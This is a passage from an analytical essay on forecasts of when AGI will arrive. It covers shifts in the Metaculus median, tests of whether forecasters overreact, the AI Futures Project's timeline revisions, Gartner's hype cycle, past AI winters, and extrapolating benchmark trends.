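In the comments on Leong's 2023 post, one reader fitted a straight line to the history of the general question. The median forecast had been moving earlier by 5.5 years per year, and on that trend the predicted date of AGI would match the current date on 9 October 2025. Using only the forecasts made since the start of 2022, the two would match on 31 October 2023. Another commenter objected that the choice of model can decide the result, and thought the data might equally show one steep drop in early 2022 with little change afterwards. AGI did not arrive on either date, and the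 median soon stopped falling so fast.

### Evidence or attention

The fall in the median forecast in April 2022 shows how hard it is to separate excitement from evidence. Leong attributed it to recent research papers, and several important models, including Google's language model PaLM, had come out in the previous few weeks. But the number of people forecasting on the question had also risen by 25% in a month, from 284 to 354. The economist Basil Halperin asked under the post whether the existing forecasters had changed their minds or people with earlier dates had joined them. The newcomers could have moved the median by themselves, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. On a question with n forecasters, roughly √n new forecasts are enough to shift the median substantially, so 284 forecasters would have required about 17, and 70 had joined.

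The next fall has a clearer cause. In May 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single neural network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. One forecaster on the question said the main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in one system. Gato did that, and the forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026. The revision was large but followed from the question's rules.

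Weeks later, forecasters hardly reacted to evidence that seems just as relevant. Google announced Minerva's large gain on the MATH benchmark on 30 June 2022, and the forecasting question includes a mathematics exam. New Savanna recorded a median forecast of 5 March 2029 on 22 June and 21 March 2029 on 3 July. Three days is a short time to react, but in April the median had moved by about nine months in two days.

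ChatGPT drew far more attention than Gato or Minerva, but the median AGI date moved little at first. It was 2028 at the end of October 2022 and October 2027 nine days after ChatGPT's release. The blogger behind New Savanna concluded that if ChatGPT had moved the date, it was "not by much."

Most of the fall in those five months came between 9 December and 24 March, with no records in between to show how much followed GPT-4. GPT-4 was relevant evidence for some of the question's requirements. OpenAI reported that it scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, around the 89th percentile, and 87.5% on a set of Winograd schemas, just short of the 90% that the question requires. GPT-4 provided no evidence about Montezuma's Revenge. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one user bet against the date because of that game and the rule about a unified system, which now looks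 like good judgement.

Publicity can also spread evidence. Some people argued in 2023 that anyone who followed the field should have changed their expectations years earlier, when researchers already had access to similar models. A commenter on Leong's 2023 post replied that, before the public release, news about AGI had sounded as breathless as promotions for cryptocurrency scams, and that people could only find out by trying GPT-4 that it worked, unlike IBM's heavily advertised Watson. For that person, ChatGPT's fame and the evidence arrived together, and predicting in March 2023 that AGI would come early was a reasonable response to both.

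The response to o3 was smaller. In the stored copies, the weakly general question gained 27 forecasters in the nine days after 21 December 2024 and only 82 in the next 200 days. The median moved two months earlier in those nine days, from 11 December to 14 October 2026, but by 18 July 2025 the Metaculus median had moved later, to 2 May 2027. Some of the reaction may be missing, because the first copy dates from the day after the announcement.

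Disappointment also moved AGI dates. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for general AI went from April 2030 to April 2033, although progress had sped up. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of programming task AI could complete had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. But Greenblatt had seen good arguments for much faster progress, such as AI that could complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August, and that had not happened. If Metaculus users had expected the same in February 2025, they had a good reason to choose later dates. Otherwise, they moved their forecast back three years even though progress was unusually fast.

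The number of forecasters is only a crude measure of excitement. News coverage or the share prices of AI companies would measure it more directly, but both also rise when a company releases a better model, so a correlation with AGI dates would not show whether excitement or evidence moved them. A better test would use days when coverage jumped without any new result, such as after a celebrity's warning or a large funding round. If the median AGI date moved earlier on those days and then drifted back, that would be good evidence that excitement had moved it.

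### Does a forecaster move too much?

We can test whether forecasters overreact in general without knowing the right reaction to GPT-4. The first test starts from the rule that a rational forecaster's probability should not move in a predictable direction. If you know today that you will give an event 70% next month, you should give it 70% now. *Shortening Timelines*, whose author's median had moved from the 2040s to the 2030s, observed that everyone's dates seemed to be moving the same way, which suggested that the estimates were biased.

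Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn the rule into a measurement. They define uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is sure. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. If the forecast goes from p to q, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. For a rational forecaster, q equals p on average, so the right side averages zero, and total movement should equal the total fall in uncertainty on average. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming surer is probably overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew before.

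Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. At the start, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0% and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50%, then goes to either 0% or 100%, and the total movement is 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is also 3/16.

Suppose a forecaster goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.3, then to 0.7. The movement is 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.50, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. The forecaster has moved more than twelve times as much as the fall in uncertainty would justify.

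But this is weak evidence of irrationality, because the rule holds only on average and a rational forecaster sometimes receives contradictory news. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a single path of forecasts starting at 0.5 rules out a rational forecaster at the usual 95% level if its movement exceeds 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is closer to 1.31. Unusually little movement in a single path cannot rule out a rational forecaster.

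The test works much better on many forecast paths than on one. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. In a large sports betting market, movement roughly matched the fall in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very short-term changes. So ordinary forecasters overreact somewhat, even on subjects that inspire much less excitement than AGI.

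This test doesn't work on a series of median dates. Dates have no fixed bounds, whereas probabilities must fall between 0 and 1, and Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values could be rational if the forecaster was uncertain enough. Someone who thinks AGI could come in 2030 or 2100 can rationally change their expected date by decades after one announcement. Medians also drift later because time passes without the event, so a date that slips slowly can mean that the forecaster is becoming more optimistic. From July 2023 to August 2025, the median date for weakly general AI moved 15 months later, but 25 months had passed, so the wait until that date fell from about 30 months to 20.

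Metaculus also publishes the quartiles, the dates by which forecasters give the event a 25% and a 75% chance. These can be used to track the probability of a fixed event, such as the announcement of weakly general AI by mid-January 2026. That probability was about 50% in July 2023. Drawing a straight line between the published dates gives 32% on 21 December 2024, 33% on 30 December, 26% in July 2025 and 25% on 31 August 2025. The probability falls to zero if it turns out that nobody met the question's rules in time.

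The movement along this path is about 0.10, while uncertainty fell by 0.25. Excitement should make movement larger than the fall in uncertainty, but here it is smaller. However, a path like this nearly always shows too little movement when an event doesn't happen before its deadline, because the probability declines in small steps. Had the event happened after August 2025, the last step would have gone from 25% to 100% and the total movement would have been 0.60. The records also have gaps of up to 17 months, so they could miss periods when forecasters became excited and calmed down again.

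Changes in forecasts on the general question also look smaller when measured as probabilities. Metaculus recorded the median moving 21 months earlier between December 2024 and February 2025, but the estimated chance of general AI by 4 April 2030 rose only from about 40% to 50%. In the 2026 copy, that chance is about 44%. The median swings widely because the distribution is so flat that a shift of a few percentage points moves it by several years.

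A more basic difficulty is that the Metaculus median combines many people's forecasts. Metaculus also asks how long it will take to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence. In March 2023 the median answer was 42.6 months, although the median dates for weakly general and general AI were about eight years apart. As one commenter noted, superintelligence should not arrive before general AI. The inconsistency remained in 2026. Adding the new median of 28.1 months to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up, and far fewer people answer the superintelligence question, but no careful single forecaster would hold all three views.

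### Did the revisions go far enough?

The second test requires known outcomes. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare forecasters' errors with the revisions they had just made. If people raise a forecast and the result is higher still, they did not raise it enough; if the result is lower, they probably raised it too much. Similarly, a group that moves a forecast date earlier has underreacted if the event happens before even the new date.

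One explanation for underreaction is that not everyone follows the news. Suppose that a discovery justifies moving a date from 2040 to 2030, but half of the forecasters have not heard about it. The average moves only to 2035, and the remaining error of five years is as large as the revision. In general, if a share λ of the forecasters has not updated, then

average error = λ / (1 − λ) × revision,

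plus an unpredictable part. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found underreaction in American inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, when on one reading professional forecasters gave new information less than half the weight it deserved. The pattern disappeared shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which everyone noticed at once. ChatGPT was similarly hard to miss, so inattention is a less likely explanation for any underreaction after its release than for the weak response to Minerva.

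The result also depends on whether researchers study individuals or groups. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual professional forecasters typically overreact while their consensus underreacts. Each forecaster gives too much weight to their own information, but the average is slow to reflect what forecasters know collectively. A platform that gives newcomers extra weight could easily behave more like an individual and overreact.

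Only a few AI forecasts from around the surge have an earlier version, a revised version and an outcome. One of them, about Python, comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which compares the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys.

| Forecast | Earlier version | Revised version | Outcome | Size of the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | 2028 (October 2022) | About mid-2025 (March 2023) | Not announced by summer 2026 | Too large |
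| MATH score for 2025, Metaculus | 88% (July 2022) | 92% (June 2023) | 94.8% | Too small |
| AI writes simple Python code, researchers | About 2027 (2022) | 2025 (2023) | 2023 or 2024 | Too small |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, researchers | 2050 (October 2023) | About 2054 (December 2024) | 2026 | Wrong direction |

The jump in FrontierMath forecasts after o3 was slightly too large, though different people answered before and after it. Of the five revisions, two went too far, two did not go far enough and one went in the wrong direction. Five cases are too few for the kind of regression Coibion and Gorodnichenko ran on decades of quarterly forecasts.

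There may still be a pattern in these forecasts. Forecasters changed their views too little on specific skills, such as solving mathematics problems and writing simple programs, and too much on the date of something called AGI. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts also revised their general expectations proportionally more than their specific ones. We would expect this if people who use an impressive chatbot form a strong impression of its general intelligence but don't work out what that implies for any particular test.

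Both halves of the pattern are uncertain. Respondents in 2023 could not give a date in the past, so some of the error on Python comes from the survey's design. The revision on weakly general AI looks too large partly because the question requires a system to play a video game. If Metaculus decides that a system from 2025 qualified, the revision was about right. For now, though, the pre-ChatGPT forecast of 2028 looks better than the revised one, since it is within about a year of the latest median.

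Metaculus users had little practice at forecasting AI ten years ahead, so their record couldn't show whether they were good at it. In March 2023 a commenter on another copy of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* posted the platform's Brier scores on AI questions, grouped by how far ahead the forecasts were made. A year before resolution, the community scored 0.254 across 13 questions, about the same as answering 50% every time. Only one AI question had a forecast from three years before it resolved.

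### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons along with its forecasts, so it is easier to see why the forecasts changed. In April 2025 it released the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The title makes the later revisions look larger than they were because, as Todd points out, the scenario showed what the group considered the most likely course of events, and its members' median forecasts were later than 2027.

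By the start of 2026 the dates had moved later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a median forecast of late 2029 for an "Automated Coder", and his co-author Eli Lifland's was early 2032. They define this as AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up.

The AI Futures Project graded its scenario in February 2026, and the results gave some support for the delay. Progress was at 65% of the predicted pace, which would put the scenario's 2027 events between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project put them between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But the 65% depended on the method. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%, and the median was 84%. Progress on the length of coding tasks AI could complete was at 104% of the pace in one version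 of the forecast and 66% of the pace in another, which the authors had drawn by mistake. By July 2026 the project had raised the overall figure to about 75%.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his to mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) give mostly measurable reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The length of task that AI could complete was doubling faster than they had assumed, and new models had stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo's new estimate of the doubling time was about four months, down from 5.5 months.

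One reason for Kokotajlo's earlier date was closer to an impression than a measurement. He had thought that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. On a simple exponential trend, that threefold reduction removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or a little over six months at the new rate. His median moved by about a year and a half, so his impression of one model may account for roughly a third of the change. The authors also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting earlier dates than theirs.

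Their next update, on 16 August, shortened their timelines only slightly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that better models and evidence had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, on 10 November, they changed their minds again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company would then do better with only automated researchers than with the best human ones and no AI. Even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

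The main cause of the revision was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November. News this surprising justifies a large revision, so the size of the revision is not a sign of excitement. The result does count against the model, because outcomes that a calibrated model gives less than a 4% chance happen less than one time in 25.

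Whether the revision was too large depends on how far METR's estimate can be trusted. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times, no higher than the figure Lifland and colleagues used for May. Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and could not confidently explain why their earlier model had been wrong. But they made several simple extrapolations rather than relying on one calculation, and these gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

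Other people moved their dates after reading the same report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. He also devotes a section to the many sceptics. Treating these revisions as separate evidence would count METR's estimate several times.

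Lifland and Kokotajlo publish each dated forecast as a full probability distribution, with versions from January, April and August 2026. Once 2027 is over, anyone will be able to see how much their probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of that year moved, and compare that with how much their uncertainty fell.

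## What earlier waves of excitement show

A sceptic in 2023 could distrust the new forecasts of when AGI would arrive without knowing why they had changed. AI had already been through at least two periods of excitement that ended in disappointment, and many people in the technology business assumed that every new invention goes through such a phase. If that assumption was right, it made sense to expect later dates than the forecasts made during the surge gave.

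### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known version of this idea is the hype cycle, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced in 1995. It is a curve of people's expectations of a technology as the technology matures, and it has five stages:

- **Innovation trigger:** a breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product.
- **Peak of inflated expectations:** publicity produces some success stories and many failures.
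- **Trough of disillusionment:** interest falls as trials disappoint, and some suppliers go out of business.
- **Slope of enlightenment:** early users work out what the technology is good for.
- **Plateau of productivity:** the technology becomes mainstream.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a 2025 paper, explains Gartner's hype curve as a combination of two simpler curves. One is a bell curve for excitement, which rises quickly and then fades, and the other is an S-curve for maturity, which grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Together they produce a peak, a dip and a final level above the starting point. Gartner says a technology often takes three to five years to pass through the stages, and that some drop out along the way.

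Gartner put generative AI at the peak of its hype cycle in August 2023. By June 2024, generative AI had passed the peak on Gartner's chart for AI, according to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting ‘Trough of Disillusionment’*. In August 2024, a Gartner analyst said it had also passed the peak on the chart for emerging technologies (Gartner, 2024), although BigDATAwire (2024) noted that it was still inside the peak region there, on the edge of the trough. In 2025, Gartner put it in the trough on its AI chart (BigDATAwire, 2025).

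Gartner's reasons were mostly about business. Companies had not yet gained the value they expected, and only 43% of organisations said their data was ready for AI. Even if the placements were right, they were not evidence that the models had stopped improving or that demand was weak. In 2025, the year of the trough, the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew nearly fivefold.

### How many technologies follow the curve

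Researchers have tested the hype cycle several times, and it has mostly done badly. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They compared Gartner's placements of three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a cleaner way of burning coal) with counts of news articles and online searches. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and recommended giving it a mathematical basis. Three technologies are too few to estimate what share follow the curve, but the criticism is serious because nobody can show that a placement is wrong without a way to measure expectations.

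In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies with its reports. They thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were still worth studying, but not necessarily with Gartner's model.

The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed the annual hype cycle charts for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared for a single year, and only a handful followed the curve even roughly. David Gerard, a critic of technology hype, gives the example of the smartphone, which first appeared in 2006 on the slope of enlightenment without having been at the peak. Mullany concluded that the typical technology doesn't follow the curve. People think it does because they misremember old predictions and forget the technologies that failed.

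*Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, an August 2024 article in The Economist, estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough of despondency never recover. Together, these figures imply that about half of these technologies enter the trough at some point (0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5). The other half either spread without a crash or never get that far.

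*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* cites contrary evidence from a 2020 study by Jari Kaivo-oja, in which most of 151 technologies went through all five stages. But Kaivo-oja worked from Gartner's charts. If Gartner's analysts expect a technology to move from the peak to the trough, they may place it there the following year. A study of the analysts' placements therefore partly tests whether they believe their own model.

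The curve is therefore a poor reason for either optimism or pessimism. Generative AI's position at the peak in 2023 did not guarantee a crash, and The Economist's figures give only a 40% chance of recovery from the trough, where it stood in 2025. The curve also could not predict what models would be able to do, such as how they would score on a mathematics test in 2025.

### The two AI winters

AI's own history is more relevant, and it begins with very confident predictions. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. That still hasn't happened, 41 years after his 1985 deadline.

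Funders lost patience with AI research in the 1970s. The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973 and found that it had not had the major impact its leaders had promised. He blamed this partly on what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten options at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ sequences to consider, so methods that worked on small test problems failed on real ones. British funding shrank to a few universities, and the period became known as the first AI winter.

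The second winter followed a boom in expert systems, programs that applied if-then rules taken from human specialists. Companies used them for jobs such as choosing the parts for a customer's computer. The market collapsed in the late 1980s, although not all the programs had failed. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) cites the computer scientist James Hendler's argument that expert systems succeeded in industry and AI researchers then "disowned" them, preferring subjects where there had been less progress. Hendler also blamed the winter on cuts in American government funding during the 1970s.

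Some forecasts from the 1980s overestimated what AI could soon do. Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project in 1982, hoping to build computers that could reason and converse within about ten years, and ended it without them. But much of the decade's AI investment went into narrow commercial products, and investors in those products could lose everything even if no one had been wrong about human-level AI.

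*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) adds a technical explanation for the winters to the usual ones about overpromising and weak hardware. It argues that mathematical limits made the early systems vulnerable but did not cause the winters by themselves. For example, in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a neural network with one layer can't perform some basic tasks, such as detecting whether exactly one of two switches is on, though a network with an extra layer can. It would have been wrong to conclude from this result that neural networks would never work, or to expect the one-layer version to lead to general intelligence.

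### Radiologists and driverless cars

Two later predictions often appear in the same list. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

The five years ended in November 2021 and the ten in November 2026, and hospitals still need radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American training programmes were offering a record 1,208 radiology places that year, and that radiologists' average income had risen by 48% since 2015, to $520,000. Hundreds of AI products for radiology already had regulatory approval, but most were designed to detect a few specific conditions, and in one study radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Hinton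 told The New York Times in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

That defence is partly fair, because a forecast about reading scans concerns capability, and the number of radiologists is a poor test of that. But Hinton's advice was about careers, and a student who followed it in 2016 would have passed up a well-paid job for no good reason.

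Driverless cars did arrive, but later than predicted. In September 2016 John Zimmer, a co-founder of the taxi company Lyft, predicted that most of its rides would be in autonomous cars within five years, which was badly wrong. In August 2024, *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) called autonomous driving perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology. It said that safe, reliable driverless cars were not imminent and that only a handful of prototypes had been tested on public roads.

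The paper based that last claim on a 2019 source, and the claim was already out of date. In the same month Waymo, Google's sister company, announced that it was giving 100,000 paid driverless rides a week. In November 2026 Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* reported that the number had passed half a million a week. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The technology still has problems. California barred Waymo from freeways that November after several of its cars drove into a construction closure.

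The history of driverless cars is good evidence that companies promised them too early, but anyone who still cited them in 2024 as an example of AI that doesn't work had missed several years of progress.

### How common the extreme predictions were

Simon's prediction is famous because it was bold and very wrong. We need a larger and less selective set of predictions to learn whether AI experts in general have been too optimistic.

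*How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, is the best-known study of past AI predictions. From a collection of 257 statements about AI, it examines 95 that gave a date for something like human-level AI. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. People had been saying "about twenty years" for decades, which suggests that they chose the number more from habit than from evidence.

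Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and sceptics have often quoted this finding. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, apparently by misreading a column about how each person had arrived at a prediction. The clustering around twenty years did not depend on that column.

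The clustering is a reason to be suspicious of researchers' median forecast in the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, which put high-level machine intelligence 24 years away, inside the traditional range. In 2022 the median had been well outside that range. But the pattern hardly applies to Metaculus users, who expected general AI in about ten years, or to executives who expected it in two to five.

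In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how extreme it was even then. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a realistic prospect for the following decades, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about useful expert systems. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts he collected came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

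A survey from the time supports him. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Most answered 20 years, 50 years or more than 50 years. The first two predictions, which pointed to 1992 and to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, were wrong. But the third group was sizeable and may have been right.

Fewer experts were therefore wildly optimistic than the usual list suggests. There are hardly any cases in which a large group of experts expected human-level AI soon and someone recorded their probabilities.

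### The record of long-range forecasts

Studies that start from a complete list of forecasts avoid much of this selection. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. A panel of experts judged the list for Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). They found that fewer than half of the innovations had happened, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

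If "very likely" meant 80 or 90%, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident overall but reasonably well calibrated about computers. Albright's explanation was that computing, unlike most of the other fields, had a steady, visible trend of falling cost and rising performance that a forecaster could extend.

In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar difference. They collected forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020 and asked experts to judge how far each had come true. The forecasts were highly accurate overall, and significantly more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those with mainly physical effects. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament also erred on physical technologies, expecting too much of hydrogen and carbon capture.

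Neither study directly tests AI forecasts. Most of the innovations on the lists were more specific than human-level intelligence, and a panel looking back may be generous about whether a vague prediction came true. Military forecasters may also have influenced the outcome, since armed forces can pay for the equipment they expect to need. Still, both collections are fairly systematic, and they don't support a general rule that technology forecasts are too optimistic. They support more caution about forecasts for cars, robots and power stations than about forecasts for software.

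### From past booms to this one

The historical argument against the surge is usually compressed into a sentence, such as "we've heard all this before". Written out, it has three premises:

1. Earlier AI booms ended in disappointment.
2. The surge was a boom of the same kind.
3. When a boom ends in disappointment, people had expected the technology to do more than it could.

The conclusion is that people in 2023 and 2024 expected AI to do more than it could. Each of the three premises is partly true, but the argument works only if all three hold.

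Earlier AI booms did disappoint, but people choose which ones to cite after the fact. They include the two AI winters and usually leave out cases such as Go, where a program beat a world champion in 2016, about a decade earlier than many experts had expected. They also leave out less well-known failures. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) describes one, a largely forgotten wave of work on web pages that machines could interpret and programs that would act for their users. Counting every boom could make the record look better or worse.

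The choice of comparison class matters even more. A simple estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the chance that the next boom will disappoint as

(d + 1) / (n + 2),

where n is the number of past booms and d is how many disappointed. With two winters and nothing else, the answer is 3/4. If we add the boom in neural networks that began in 2012 and count it as a success, the answer falls to 3/5. If we instead treat the surge's predictions as ordinary forecasts about computing, Albright's figure suggests that only about a fifth should fail. All these classes are defensible, and a sceptic and an enthusiast will each find one to suit them.

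The rule also wrongly treats each AI boom as an equally good guide to the next. Simon's machines had a tiny fraction of the computing power behind GPT-4, so their failure is weak evidence about what GPT-4's successors could do. And if a hard problem takes several attempts, the successful one will also come after a series of failures.

The third premise is the weakest, because investors can lose money on a technology that works. After 2000, shares in internet companies crashed and telecom companies that had borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, yet the internet kept spreading. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) compares that period with the building of AI data centres, which might also exceed demand. It treats AI as a possible general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions. Companies can build too much of such a technology even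 when it is valuable.

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) presents a model of boom and bust with a similar implication. In this model, when demand recovers quickly, investment and supply rush in and overshoot, and each boom and bust tends to be larger than the last. This is a reason to worry about AI companies' shares, but not to expect lower test scores, unless investment falls for long enough to reduce the money for research.

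Commentators during the surge often failed to separate AI companies' share prices from what AI could do. *The air begins to leak out of the overinflated AI bubble*, a Los Angeles Times column from September 2024, opened with a one-day fall in Nvidia's shares that had cut Jensen Huang's wealth by almost $10 billion on paper. It then said that businesses were struggling to find uses for AI and that chatbots still made up answers. Those complaints were reasonable, but the share price was no help in judging them, and OpenAI announced its o3 model less than four months later.

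Newell and Simon's chess forecast took about four times as long to come true as they had said, and Simon's 1965 forecast has already taken three times as long without coming true. A cautious reader might therefore have tripled the waiting time in every forecast from the surge. Applying that rule to forecasts whose outcomes we know gives some idea of whether it would have helped.

| Forecast | Date given | Date with the wait tripled | What happened |
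|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Mid-2029 | Not yet |
| Metaculus, March 2023: weakly general AI | About mid-2025 | About the end of 2029 | Still open in the latest record, from July to October 2026 |
| Metaculus, June 2023: gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2028 | About 2038 | 2025 |
| AI researchers, October 2023: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 2050 | About 2104 | 2026 |

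Tripling the predicted wait would have improved the two forecasts about general ability and made the two about mathematics much worse. Four forecasts are too few, and these are too familiar, to give a reliable rule, but the difference makes sense because Simon's prediction that machines would do "any work" resembles Musk's far more than a forecast about a mathematics contest. Someone who had learned only from Simon's prediction would have been right to doubt Musk's, but would also have expected AI to take until the next century to solve its first famous open problem.

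## What forecasters could have done better

Anyone who knows the outcomes can find a rule that would have improved the forecasts, so a rule counts as a remedy only if forecasters could have used it in 2023 and it would have brought their forecasts closer to what happened. Some people were already looking for better methods then. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere (2023) listed reasons why forecasting AI was hard, including that people who excel at ordinary forecasting questions may not be suited to long-term ones.

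### Extending a trend on a suitable scale

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 20% in a year. The simplest forecast is that it will keep rising by ten points a year. Another is that it will double every year, but that soon gives a score above 100%. A third is that the odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, will keep growing at the same rate. The odds rose from 1/9 to 1/4, or 2.25-fold. Multiplying by 2.25 again gives odds of 0.56, or a score of 36%, for the next year, and 1.27, or 56%, for the year after.

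| Method | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add ten points a year | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Double every year | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | Impossible |
| Multiply the odds by 2.25 | 10% | 20% | 36% | 56% | 74% |

If the odds grow at a constant rate, a score rises fastest around 50% and slows near 100%, which makes sense for a test whose last few problems are the hardest. Statisticians had used the odds scale for decades, so any forecaster could have used it in 2023.

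Extrapolating from earlier scores would not always have helped. The best MATH score rose from 50.3% in June 2022 to 69.6% in June 2023. If the odds of a correct answer had kept growing at the same rate, the score would have reached 89% by December 2024. A straight line gives about 98.5%, which was closer to the actual 94.8%, but the same line passes 100% within another month. Metaculus users came closer than either method, with a forecast of 92%. No smooth curve through earlier scores would have predicted o3's jump on ARC-AGI-1.

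The choice of scale matters most when scores are low, because forecasts that add points fall furthest behind there. But some forecasters in 2022 seem to have made a more basic mistake by expecting a fast trend to nearly stop. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared forecasts from its 2022 tournament with the growth rates that the research group Epoch AI used in a model of AI progress. Epoch AI's range for annual growth in training spending was 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters' range was 6% to 11% and the experts' was 6% to 20%. Over six years, spending would grow nearly sixfold at the low end of Epoch AI's range, but less than twofold at the high end of the superforecasters'. Extending the past growth in spending would have brought their forecasts much closer to the investment boom that followed.

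### When the trend itself changes

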